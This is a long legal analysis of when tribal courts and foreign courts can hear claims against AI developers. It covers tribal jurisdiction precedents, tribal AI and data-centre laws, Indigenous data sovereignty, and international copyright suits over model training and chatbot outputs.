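Who owns the land matters a great deal. The federal government holds much reservation land in trust for tribes, but private owners, many of them non-Indian, hold other plots on the same reservations. This mix results largely from an 1887 law under which Congress divided reservations into individual plots that owners could later sell.

In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the Crow Tribe's attempt to stop nonmembers from hunting and fishing on its reservation. The Court agreed that the tribe could keep nonmembers off tribal land or charge them a fee to enter, but held that it had no such power on land that nonmembers owned. The Court's general rule is that a tribe's inherent authority does not extend to the activities of nonmembers.

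The Court allowed two exceptions. Under the consent exception, a tribe may regulate nonmembers who enter "consensual relationships with the tribe or its members", such as contracts, leases and other commercial dealings. Under the threat exception, it may regulate the conduct of non-Indians on their own land within the reservation if that conduct threatens or directly affects the tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare.

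Courts later read both exceptions narrowly. In *Atkinson Trading Co. v. Shirley* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Navajo Nation tax on guests at a hotel on privately owned land inside its reservation. The Nation pointed out that the hotel relied on Navajo police, fire and medical services and that its owner held a licence to trade with Indians, but the Court held that neither fact meant the guests had consented to pay the tax. Agreeing to one kind of tribal regulation does not commit a company to every other kind.

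In *Dollar General v. Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians* (2016), the Supreme Court left unsettled whether tribal courts may hear injury claims against outside companies. A 13-year-old Choctaw boy was working in a Dollar General store on tribal land through the tribe's job-training programme. His family sued the company in tribal court, alleging that the store's manager had sexually assaulted him. A federal appeals court held that the company had consented to tribal authority by joining the programme. After Justice Antonin Scalia's death, the Supreme Court split four to four, which left that ruling in place but set no national precedent. The Court decided no Indian law cases in its 2024 and 2025 terms, the first such gap since before 1970.

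### Acting on a reservation without going there

The closest precedent for AI is an insurance dispute. The Suquamish Tribe in Washington State had insured its property and businesses, and it sued the insurers in its own court when they refused to pay for losses from the Covid-19 pandemic. None of the insurers' employees had ever been on the reservation, and a broker and another firm had arranged the policies.

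In *Lexington Ins. Co. v. Smith* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, nevertheless upheld the tribal court's jurisdiction, and most of its judges declined to reconsider the decision. The three judges who had decided the case stressed that the insurers designed their policies for tribes, contracted with this tribe for years, and covered almost $242 million worth of buildings on tribal land. They thought these facts showed that the insurers had acted on the reservation. They doubted that anyone would have objected to the tribal court's jurisdiction if an insurance agent had met a tribal official one foot inside the boundary.

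Judge Patrick Bumatay, writing for the dissenters, replied that a tribe's power stops at its borders and that nothing relevant had happened inside them. One of his examples was a foreign software designer who updates a slot machine for a tribal casino and is then sued for product liability in tribal court. The dissenters also called tribal courts unfair to outsiders, because the Bill of Rights does not bind them, tribal law is often unwritten, and the jurors are usually tribal members. The other side answered that many tribes now have extensive codes and appeal courts, and that Suquamish judges must be licensed lawyers with fixed terms. A 1968 federal statute also guarantees most of the rights in the Bill of Rights in tribal courts.

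The ruling still stands. The Supreme Court refused to review it on 19 May 2025 (Kennedys, *Insurers remain subject to tribal jurisdiction in the Ninth Circuit*), and the Ninth Circuit has since followed it in a case about the Cabazon Band, a California tribe (Snell & Wilmer, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Tribal Court Jurisdiction in Lexington Insurance Dispute*). The Ninth Circuit also covers Arizona, home of the hypothetical user who took a chatbot's wrong advice about heart medicine.

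### A clinic's contract with an AI vendor

Suppose that user's tribe runs a clinic on tribal land and buys an AI tool that drafts patients' notes. The contract allows the vendor to use the records only for that purpose, but the vendor also trains another product on them. The tribe has a strong argument that it can sue in its own court, because the contract is a consensual relationship, the claim arises directly from it, and the contract covers a service on tribal land. If the vendor had designed the tool for tribal clinics, the facts would closely resemble those in *Lexington*.

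The argument is less certain elsewhere in the country. Even when a company has consented, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, also asks whether the tribe needs the rule to control entry to its land, govern itself or manage its internal affairs. A rule on health care for the tribe's own citizens should pass that test more easily than a rule on insurance.

Who runs the clinic also matters. In *MacArthur v. San Juan County* (2007), the Tenth Circuit denied the Navajo Nation jurisdiction over an employment dispute at a clinic inside its reservation. The clinic stood on non-Indian land, and a subdivision of the state of Utah ran it.

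A suit against the company that developed the underlying model is much less certain. If the vendor only rents access to that model through an API, the developer has a contract with the vendor but not with the tribe. The insurers in *Lexington* also dealt through intermediaries, but they issued policies to the tribe itself. No court has decided whether the consent exception covers a developer whose only contract is with the vendor, and the narrow reading in *Atkinson* suggests it may not.

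### A chatbot used at home

The hypothetical user subscribed to the chatbot directly, so the clinic's contract is irrelevant. The consent exception covers dealings with a tribe's members as well as its government, and the user's subscription is a commercial contract. The user also read the advice and suffered the injury on the reservation. These facts give a tribal court a plausible argument for jurisdiction, but no higher court has ruled on it.

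The developer would answer that it offers the same service to everyone and may not know that this customer lives on a reservation. *Lexington*, by contrast, depended heavily on insurance written for tribes and on property located on their land. A Seventh Circuit case about online loans, *Jackson v. Payday Financial* (2014), also weakens the user's position, because the court held that purely online dealings did not involve the tribe's sovereignty over its land. But the borrowers in *Jackson* were nonmembers who lived elsewhere, and a tribal member owned the lender. A customer injured at home on tribal land has a better argument than that lender did. The argument would be weaker if the home stood on privately owned land, and weaker still if the person used a free chatbot without an account.

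The threat exception is unlikely to cover a single injury, however serious. In *Plains Commerce Bank* (2008), the Supreme Court said that the conduct must endanger the tribal community, not merely harm it. A tribe could make a stronger argument if a chatbot repeatedly gave its citizens dangerous medical advice or misled many of them about a tribal election. The developer would still object that it did nothing inside the reservation. Its terms of service may also require disputes to go to another court or to arbitration.

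### A model trained on language recordings

Now suppose a developer in California copies recordings of the tribe's elders from public websites and trains a speech model on them. The tribe may regard some of the recorded stories as sacred, or as suitable only for certain seasons or listeners. This use of the recordings may be the injury that matters most to the tribe, but it is also the one over which the tribal court has the weakest claim to jurisdiction.

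The developer has no contract with the tribe or its members, and it copied the files and trained the model elsewhere. In *Hornell Brewing* (1998), the Eighth Circuit held that a tribal court had no jurisdiction over a similar dispute about a malt liquor named Crazy Horse, after the Lakota leader. The breweries made and sold it outside the Rosebud Sioux reservation, and their only link to the reservation was advertising on the internet. The developer would rely on the same reasoning, even if the tribe could show real damage to its culture.

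The tribe would have a much better case if a linguist who had worked on the reservation under a research agreement broke that agreement by giving the recordings to the developer. It could sue the linguist in tribal court under the consent exception, though probably not the developer. The tribe might also be able to sue the developer there if the developer had copied the files from the tribe's website after accepting terms of use that named the tribal court, but this is untested. In most other cases the tribe would have to sue in state or federal court, under laws that rarely treat a language or a traditional story as the property of a people.

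### From a tribal judgment to money in California

A company that disputes a tribal court's jurisdiction must normally argue the point in the tribal courts first, including on appeal. It can then ask a federal court to decide the question afresh. A small vendor may settle rather than litigate in both court systems.

If the injured user won damages, they would have to collect them in California, where the developer has its money. The constitutional duty that makes Californian courts honour an Arizona judgment does not clearly cover tribal court judgments. California has a statute for enforcing tribal money judgments, but the developer could resist payment by arguing again that the tribal court lacked jurisdiction. The statute also excludes fines and other penalties, so a tribal regulator that fined the developer would have much the same difficulty collecting in California as the French regulator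 has had collecting from Clearview in New York.

### What tribes have enacted

*Tribal Nations and AI Governance*, a University of Oklahoma briefing (Fitzpatrick, 2025), reports that no federally recognised tribe was believed to have passed a law on the risks of AI as of September 2025. The finding covers only legislation, not executive orders or internal policies.

The best-known internal policy is the Cherokee Nation's 2024 order on how its employees may use AI. Leeds, Phillips and Bledsoe Downes, in *Proactive Solutions in Implementing Tribal Digital Sovereignty*, describe it as the first AI policy of a tribal government. It draws on Cherokee values such as *gadugi*, or working together, and is meant to keep tribal data from leaking through AI tools. For example, an employee who asks a public chatbot to improve a grant application may paste in information about the tribe. The order applies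 to the Cherokee Nation's own staff, so the tribe can enforce it without having to argue jurisdiction under *Montana*, but it puts no duty on the chatbot's developer.

Tribal lawmakers have acted more forcefully on data centres. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma put a moratorium on them on 7 March 2026, after a start-up asked it to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The moratorium covered even discussions with developers. Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Tribes*, found no other tribal law on data centres as of 1 May. The Cherokee Nation had set up a task force to study their effects on its economy and natural resources, and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation's council had rejected a plan that included a data centre after citizens became involved.

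The Northern Cheyenne Tribe in Montana went further on 6 October 2026, when its council voted unanimously to ban data centres on tribal land. The ban covers current and future projects, including any that promoters describe as AI infrastructure or cloud campuses, according to *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026). The council cited pressure on water supplies and the risk of higher utility bills.

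This ban has a strong legal basis because *Montana* confirmed that a tribe can keep outsiders off its own land. To stop a data centre on private land inside the reservation, the tribe would need one of the exceptions. The resolution already calls data centres contrary to the tribe's "health, general welfare, resource protection, and sovereign interests", wording that closely follows the threat exception. A court would also find it easier to see a threat in a water shortage than in a chatbot's answers. But a developer kept off the reservation can build elsewhere and offer the same model to the reservation's residents.

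Congress could give tribes powers that the courts have not recognised. The Senate has unanimously passed the Tribal Access to Electronic Evidence Act, according to Native News Online's *Native News Weekly (October 4, 2026)* (2026). The bill would amend the federal law on stored communications to let tribal courts order companies to hand over emails and messages in criminal investigations. Tribal courts would have to follow the warrant procedures in the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968.

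The bill went to the House and will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law by then. It would let a tribal judge send an order directly to a technology company without proof that the company had consented to tribal authority. Whether such an order could cover a suspect's chatbot conversations would depend on whether the older law protects them as stored communications. The bill's main provisions do not mention chatbots, and it would create no duties about how models behave.

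### Codes, contracts, easements and registration

Leeds and her co-authors argue that tribes should not wait for Congress. They recommend four legal tools that work together, and they think most tribes could have basic versions of all four within a year.

A tribal code would state which digital activities the tribe regulates. It might cover any company that collects data from 25 or more citizens, does more than $50,000 of digital business a year in the tribe's territory, or stores any of the tribal government's data. One model text would require the tribal council's approval before anyone trained AI on the tribe's languages, songs or ceremonies. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Through data governance, tribes protect “digital land” and build tribal economies* (2026), Traci Morris, who directs the American Indian Policy Institute at Arizona State University, advises tribes to begin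 with health and financial data, which are the easiest to defend and the most often misused.

Contracts with suppliers would state that the tribe owns its data and anything the supplier derives from it. The article's sample clause for health technology gives the supplier 30 days after the contract ends to return the data in a portable format and 45 days to destroy its copies. The tribe could also audit the supplier every quarter.

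Easements that let a company run cables or put equipment on tribal land would expressly preserve the tribe's authority over that land. This wording is meant to address *Strate v. A-1 Contractors* (1997), in which the Supreme Court treated a state highway across tribal land much like non-Indian land because the tribe had kept no right to control it. The tribal court therefore could not hear a case about a crash between two nonmembers on that road.

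The fourth tool is a business register that includes companies with a large digital presence but no local office. Through it, companies learn which tribal laws apply to them, and the tribe gets someone to contact, much as the EU does through the AI Act's authorised representative.

Leeds and colleagues warn that courts may treat a tribe's authority as surrendered if the tribe never asserts it. The cases support this only in part. The Navajo Nation had a written tax law in *Atkinson* and lost, while the Suquamish Tribe had no insurance regulations and won. A code gives companies fair notice and gives judges law to apply, but it does not give the tribe power over a developer if neither *Montana* exception applies. A threshold of 25 citizens would therefore be hard to enforce against a company that only scraped their data from the web.

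Contracts are probably the most useful of the four tools, because they can create the consent that courts look for. But they can also take a dispute away from the tribe's courts and laws. A standard software contract might require that disputes be heard only in Delaware courts, under Delaware law. If the clinic signed it and later sued in tribal court, the supplier would ask to move the case to Delaware. A judge there would probably enforce the clause and apply Delaware law, so the tribe's privacy code might never apply. If the contract didn't mention courts or governing law, the clinic would have a good claim to be heard in tribal court.

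An arbitration clause can also waive a tribe's immunity from suit. In *C & L Enterprises* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a tribe had waived its immunity by signing a building contract that required arbitration and allowed courts to enforce the result.

A tribe may not be able to undo such a promise by passing a code later. Wilton Rancheria, a tribe in California, signed a labour agreement with a union in 2017 and passed its own labour ordinance in 2019. When the tribe and the union disagreed about which procedure governed a union election, an arbitrator chose the one in the agreement, and two federal courts upheld the decision. It is therefore safer for a tribe to settle the wording of its contracts before a supplier has its data. Leeds and her co-authors say that suppliers will often accept tribal law if the tribe holds firm and offers fair arbitration, though a small tribe buying a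 standard subscription from a large developer may have little bargaining power.

### Tribal immunity and outside firms

Some outside companies have tried to use tribal sovereignty to avoid other governments' rules. A tribe is immune from lawsuits unless it agrees to be sued or Congress allows the suit, and this immunity covers its commercial activities outside the reservation. Businesses tied closely enough to the tribe to count as its "arms" share the immunity.

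Online lenders used this immunity extensively. A tribal company would offer loans at interest rates that state law prohibited, and an outside firm often did much of the work. In *Martorello v. Williams*, borrowers in Virginia sued over such loans. The appeals court held that the tribal lenders were arms of their tribes and therefore immune. Matt Martorello, a non-Indian who had provided services to the lending business, was not immune. The trial court ruled that Virginia could regulate the loans because online lending to its residents took place off the reservation, and it found Martorello liable under federal racketeering law. The Tribal Supreme Court Project reports that the appeals court agreed and that the Supreme Court declined the case on 23 February 2026.

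Courts have also objected to clauses in the loan contracts that sent borrowers to tribal arbitration under tribal law alone. Some judges refused to enforce these clauses because they would have removed borrowers' rights under federal law. In *Jackson*, the promised arbitration did not exist. The Tribal Supreme Court Project's *Indian Law Cases at SCOTUS* lists a petition by another online lender, the company behind WithU Loans, as pending.

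In 2017, the drug company Allergan transferred the patents on its eye medicine Restasis to the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe in New York, which licensed them back. Allergan paid the tribe $13.75 million at the start and promised up to $15 million a year. In return, the tribe claimed sovereign immunity and asked the US patent office to drop a review of whether the patents were valid.

The patent office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2018. Tribal immunity does not protect against the federal government, and the court reasoned that although competitors had asked for the review, a federal agency was conducting it to reconsider rights the government had granted. A judge in Texas, who had separately found the patents invalid, had already expressed concern that Allergan was trying to rent the tribe's immunity.

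An AI developer that transferred its model to a tribal company and licensed it back would meet the same objections. The developer would have no immunity of its own, and California could still reach its employees and bank accounts. Federal agencies could still investigate the tribal company. A court might also find that the company was not an arm of the tribe if outsiders controlled it and took most of the profit. Even a valid claim of immunity only prevents a lawsuit against the tribe, and the tribe and its partners must still follow state law when they do business off the reservation.

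Courts have good reason to resist these arrangements, since immunity exists to protect a tribe's government and treasury, not an outside company that pays to use it. But Carter and Rotman argue that states have used disputes over tribal business to extend their power and weaken treaties. Online businesses have also paid for public services and jobs on reservations with few other sources of income. A rule that exposes outside partners to lawsuits while leaving genuine tribal enterprises immune, as in *Martorello*, seems a reasonable compromise.

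### Data governance through principles and licences

Many Indigenous groups describe their aim as data sovereignty, meaning that a people should govern information about its members, land and culture. The best-known international statement of this idea is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues set out in a 2020 article. Under these principles, a whole people has an interest in the data, whereas most privacy law requires only each individual's consent. For example, one speaker may agree to share a recording that the rest of the community thinks nobody should publish.

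CARE is not law. Leeds and her co-authors complain that a supplier can claim to follow it while profiting from a tribe's data, so they want tribes to write its principles into codes and contracts.

First Nations in Canada have a related set of principles called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Researchers often accept them as a condition of working with a community, so the principles gain force through research agreements and ethics reviews. Māori groups in New Zealand have developed their own principles and have also used licences. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, built speech-recognition software from recordings its community contributed. It shares its work under a licence that requires users to respect Māori values and benefit Māori people. Ordinary Canadian and New Zealand courts can enforce contracts and copyright licences, so neither approach needs an Indigenous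 court with power over outsiders.

A licence gives little protection against a developer that takes recordings from the open web without accepting any terms. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, its 2022 speech-recognition system, listed more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio in the training data, and Te Hiku publicly criticised the company for using the language without its speakers' permission. Possession, the last of the OCAP principles, may offer more protection in practice, because a community that keeps its recordings on its own servers can refuse a developer's request before training begins.

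## Training-data lawsuits and the choice of forum

A newspaper or photo agency whose work ends up in a training set has a legal tool that most language communities lack, because copyright plainly covers its articles and pictures. But an author holds a separate copyright in each country, and under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty since 1886, the law of the country where the author claims protection determines what counts as infringement. For example, a French novelist owns French, American and Indian copyrights in the same novel, but someone who copies it onto a server in Oregon can normally infringe only the American one.

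Location matters because countries disagree about whether training needs permission. American courts apply "fair use", a defence they judge case by case. Canada has a narrower defence, fair dealing. As the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains, the copying must serve a listed purpose, such as research, education, parody or news reporting, and must also be fair. The EU permits text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out. Japan and Singapore have broader exceptions with no opt-out.

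A claimant can allege that a work was copied during training, stored in the model's weights, or reproduced in its answers. Suppose the invented Californian company copied a Lyon writer's poem in California while training its chatbot. If the weights contain the poem, another copy exists wherever the company keeps them, perhaps in an Irish data centre. If the chatbot reproduces the poem for a reader in Lyon, a copy appears in France. The writer might sue in any of these places, under a different law in each.

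### Copying during training

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability is an English company, so the High Court clearly had power over it, but the location of the training posed a difficulty. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, by trial Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and had abandoned its main claims about training and outputs.

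Getty could perhaps have asked the English judge to apply American copyright law. The UK Supreme Court allowed such a claim in 2011, in a dispute over *Star Wars* helmets. But Stability could have relied on fair use, and Getty chose to bring a separate case in the United States. Getty first sued in Delaware, where Stability contested jurisdiction, and refiled in Northern California in 2025. That case was still undecided when the English court ruled, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*.

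On 24 November 2026, Canada's Federal Court struck out four authors' proposed class action against Meta at an early stage because the company had copied the books and trained its Llama models in the US, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). Similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec.

A claim about training therefore usually ends up in the developer's home country, which for the largest developers outside China is the United States. Outcomes there have been mixed for copyright holders. In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books could be fair use. Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion that year because it had also downloaded pirated copies. More recently, a federal appeals court held that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a rival legal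 research service on headnotes from Westlaw, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports. Ross competed directly with the source of its training data, so the ruling does not settle whether training chatbots is fair use.

### Copies inside the weights

Getty used its surviving copyright claim to try to get around the fact that Stable Diffusion was trained abroad. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* summarises Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was such an article because training it in the UK would have broken British law.

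On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of Getty's argument, holding that an "article" can be intangible and so can include a set of model weights (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it had never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures. Getty did win a limited trade mark claim, because early versions of the model sometimes generated images with Getty's watermark.

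Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, and the appeal was still pending in May 2026. If Getty wins, a developer could train a model abroad and still face liability for distributing its weights in Britain. The ruling would matter most for open-weight models, because a model that stays on American servers and serves British users through an API never enters the country as an article.

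A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court took a different view of model weights. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. ChatGPT could reproduce them almost word for word from simple prompts, and the court concluded that the model had memorised them. It treated memorisation as copying, even though no single parameter contains a line of a song. The court held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because keeping whole lyrics in a finished model went beyond analysing them.

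TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the court found infringement in both the model and its outputs, issued an injunction, ordered disclosure, and left the amount of damages to be decided later. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The case was pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026, so the ruling was not yet final.

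The two courts had different evidence. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so a language model may be trained on the same words hundreds of times, while most stock photographs leave no recognisable trace in an image generator. An English judge shown a model that reproduced whole songs might well have found that it contained a copy. Even on the same evidence, the courts could still disagree about whether model weights that can reproduce a text count as a copy of it.

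Even the Munich approach has a geographical limit. If a developer kept no copy of the weights in Germany, it could argue that the stored lyrics infringed another country's copyright, not Germany's. A claim based on the model's answers avoids that problem.

### Copies in the answers

A chatbot that shows song lyrics to someone in Munich delivers them in Germany, wherever the company trained the model. EU rules let a claimant sue an EU company in its home country or where the harm occurs. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2015 that online copyright harm can occur wherever people can see the work, but a court that hears a case on that basis may award damages only for harm in its own country. GEMA sued an American OpenAI company and its Irish subsidiary, as Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* notes. The EU rules cover the Irish company, while German rules decide when a German court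 can hear a claim against the American one.

In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher sued Google Ireland in Hungary, alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot had summarised the publisher's article about a pop singer's plan to keep dolphins near Lake Balaton. The publisher relied partly on a special EU right over the online use of press articles. In April 2025 a court near Budapest asked the Court of Justice how to interpret that right and the copyright rules on training.

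Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, published an opinion on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The relevant conduct happened when Gemini retrieved articles from the web and based its answers to users' questions on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The opinion treats this as an online use of the articles and finds that applying the EU press right to it respects the principle of territoriality.

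Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, writes that under the proposed approach, a summary may infringe if it lets readers skip the article or if Google scraped past a paywall to produce it, but anyone may still repeat the facts. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. If they cannot, a right to refuse or charge for summaries may bring them little money.

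Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* reports that the opinion does not bind the Court, which was still deliberating in November 2026. The Court's judgment will bind courts in all 27 member states on the interpretation of EU law, so it may also influence OpenAI's appeal in Munich.

### Suing at home in Ontario and Delhi

A court can have power over a developer even if the local copyright statute does not cover the developer's conduct. This distinction between jurisdiction to adjudicate and jurisdiction to prescribe explains why Canadian news publishers could defeat OpenAI on jurisdiction in the same month that Canadian authors lost to Meta.

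The publishers, including the Toronto Star's owner, the Globe and Mail and the public broadcaster, sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024. OpenAI wanted an American court to hear the case. In November 2025 Justice Kimmel allowed it to proceed in Ontario against six of the ten OpenAI companies that the publishers had sued. Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, sets out three connections that the judge found:

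- Some of the companies did business in Ontario by collecting data from websites, advertising and selling their services there.
- The publishers had a "good arguable case" that some copying took place in Ontario, which is a low threshold at this stage.
- The dispute involved contracts connected with Ontario, since the publishers' websites had terms of use that they accused OpenAI of breaking.

The judge inferred that OpenAI did business in Ontario from online activity alone. Sookman argues that this overlooked Supreme Court of Canada decisions that require a physical presence. He also cites Federal Court decisions holding that a reproduction occurs only where the copy is fixed in material form. On that view, reading an article from an Ontario server and storing it in Texas would not infringe Canadian copyright. The contract claim also has a weakness, because the judge did not examine whether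 OpenAI knew of the websites' terms or how an automated crawler could accept them.

OpenAI lost its appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The original ruling had left open whether the Canadian Copyright Act covers the alleged copying, and OpenAI can still argue that it does not. Eleven days later, the same defence ended the authors' case in the Federal Court. The publishers may therefore keep their case in Ontario and still lose much of the claim about training. Their claims about contracts and services sold in Canada do not depend entirely on where OpenAI built its models.

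ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. OpenAI argued that the court had no jurisdiction because the company had no office in India and did not train or store its models there. It also said that American litigation obliged it to preserve training data that ANI wanted it to delete. If so, complying with an Indian deletion order could have put the company in breach of its duties to an American court.

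ANI had a good reason to choose Delhi because India's Copyright Act lets an owner sue where the owner lives or does business, in addition to the usual grounds for jurisdiction. That rule helps determine which Indian court can hear the case, but a judge must still decide whether Indian law covers copying on foreign servers. Book publishers, news companies and the music industry sought to intervene, and the world map in *WORLD Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists groups representing all three as intervenors.

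| Case | Argument about place | Result so far | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Getty v. Stability AI*, London | Stability trained the model outside the UK | Getty lost on importing the model and won a limited trade mark claim | Appeal on the import claim pending in May 2026 |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich | Lyrics reached users in Germany, wherever training occurred | Infringement in the model and its answers | OpenAI's appeal pending in May 2026 |
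| *Toronto Star v. OpenAI*, Ontario | OpenAI wanted the case heard in the US | Ontario has jurisdiction over six companies | Appeal dismissed in November 2026, infringement undecided |
| *ANI v. OpenAI*, Delhi | OpenAI had no office or model servers in India | No ruling known | On the February 2026 world map of AI copyright suits |
| *Like Company v. Google*, Hungary and the EU | Whether the EU press right can cover a chatbot's answers | Adviser says some answers may infringe | Court of Justice judgment awaited in November 2026 |

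Claimants choose forums too, though most have sued at home. Canadian publishers brought another case in Ontario in October 2026, this time against Anthropic, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026). *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm that represents the publishers in the OpenAI case, lists proposed class actions in Canada against Apple, Microsoft, Google and others, and says that many defendants contest jurisdiction. Suing in several provinces gives claimants more than one chance at a favourable ruling, but developers can also use any of those cases to try to establish a defence.

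### How developers influence the choice

The simplest way for a developer to influence the choice of forum is to choose where it trains. Getty's claim about training failed because Stability had used computers outside the UK, though Stability may not have chosen them for that reason. The choice also depends on the availability of engineers, cheap electricity and large clusters of chips. Many of the companies that rent out such clusters are American.

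The developer also chooses which subsidiary deals with customers. Since February 2024, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has contracted with users in most of Europe. This gives European claimants a defendant inside the EU, but it also helps OpenAI deal mainly with Ireland's regulator under the GDPR. Because OpenAI is divided into many companies, four of them were able to leave the Ontario case, but the publishers could continue against those with stronger connections to the province.

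Terms of service can determine where a customer's dispute is decided. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for users outside Europe required "final and binding arbitration", in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge, though new users could opt out within 30 days. The terms applied Californian law and sent most remaining disputes to courts in San Francisco. Google's May 2024 terms, which also covered Gemini, did not require arbitration. They applied Californian law and sent disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, where Google has its headquarters, but allowed users to sue locally where local law required it.

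Consumer law often overrides contract clauses that choose where a dispute is heard or which law applies. In the EU, a company cannot use its standard terms to take away a consumer's right to sue at home, or choose a foreign law to avoid the mandatory protections of the consumer's home country. Ontario and Quebec both restrict clauses that force consumers into arbitration. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a Facebook clause choosing Californian courts against a woman in British Columbia who had sued over privacy.

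American courts are much more willing to enforce arbitration clauses, including those that rule out class actions. If the invented company used terms like OpenAI's, the user in Arizona who took the chatbot's bad medical advice would therefore probably have to go to arbitration, while the user in Lyon who took it could go to a French court.

These clauses offer little protection against most claims about training, because a songwriter or newspaper can sue without being a customer. If a publisher had opened an account to test a chatbot, the developer might argue that the publisher had accepted its terms. In the Ontario case, the publishers similarly argued that OpenAI had accepted their terms by scraping their websites, and the judge was willing to let them make that argument.

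### Asking a court to step aside

Even if a court has jurisdiction, a developer may ask it to decline the case in favour of another court. Lawyers call this *forum non conveniens* ("inconvenient forum"). In Canada, the defendant must show that the other court is clearly more appropriate. Judges consider where the witnesses and evidence are, which law applies, and whether two courts might reach inconsistent results.

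OpenAI had an obvious argument for litigating in the United States, where most of its engineers and records are and where publishers were already suing it. Cottier and McCann explain in *Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute* that Justice Kimmel nonetheless found that the US was not a clearly more appropriate forum. The claims concerned Canadian publications and Canadian copyright, and electronic records are easier to move than physical evidence.

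This argument is harder to make in the EU. In 2005 the Court of Justice held that when EU rules give a national court jurisdiction over a defendant based in the EU, the court cannot decline the case merely because a court outside the EU would be more suitable. A developer's Irish subsidiary, if sued in Ireland, could not get the case sent to California on that ground. An EU subsidiary that helps a developer deal with regulators also makes it harder for the developer to keep lawsuits in the United States.

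### Whether developers move to escape the law

Governments also choose how attractive to make their courts and laws. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes governments competing through AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property to promote their national interests. Companies respond strategically and sometimes try to capture the rule-making process. A government that imposes stricter rules than its neighbours risks losing business to them through regulatory arbitrage. If each government instead closes its market to products made under other rules, the global market fragments and companies have to satisfy many separate regimes.

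The article argues that this trade-off may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. But AI is so valuable that governments will also be tempted to protect their own companies, which pushes them towards isolation. Copyright fits this account well. In September 2026 the US government sided with OpenAI in the New York Times' lawsuit against it, according to AFP's *U.S. government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). A ruling for the newspaper would affect the cost of training in the United States compared with Japan or Singapore.

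There is much less evidence that developers move to escape copyright law. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that burdensome rules might drive developers to places with fewer restrictions, but names none that have moved. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) makes a similar claim about companies exploiting permissive countries, also without an example.

Better evidence of relocation comes from outside copyright law. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. Manus, a maker of AI agents founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 while the United States was restricting investment in Chinese AI. These examples suggest that companies will move when the law blocks something they urgently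 need, such as chips or capital. There is no well-documented case of a major developer moving its training because of copyright.

Changing the place of incorporation would do little in a copyright case, because infringement depends on where the copying occurs. Moving the training could help the developer against a claim about the training itself, but it would not prevent a claim in Germany over lyrics the chatbot recites there. The developer would also still need to satisfy the rules for selling in Europe.

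### The EU's attempt to cover training abroad

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs from text and data mining. Publishers usually opt out in a machine-readable form, such as a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone. The Act's preamble extends the developers' duty to training abroad so that no company gains an advantage over European competitors by training under weaker copyright rules.

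The Act makes respect for opt-outs a condition of selling the model in Europe, but it does not make copying in California an infringement of French copyright. If the hypothetical company ignored the Lyon poet's opt-out while training in California, an American court might find the copying fair use, but the AI Office could still object to the company's policy.

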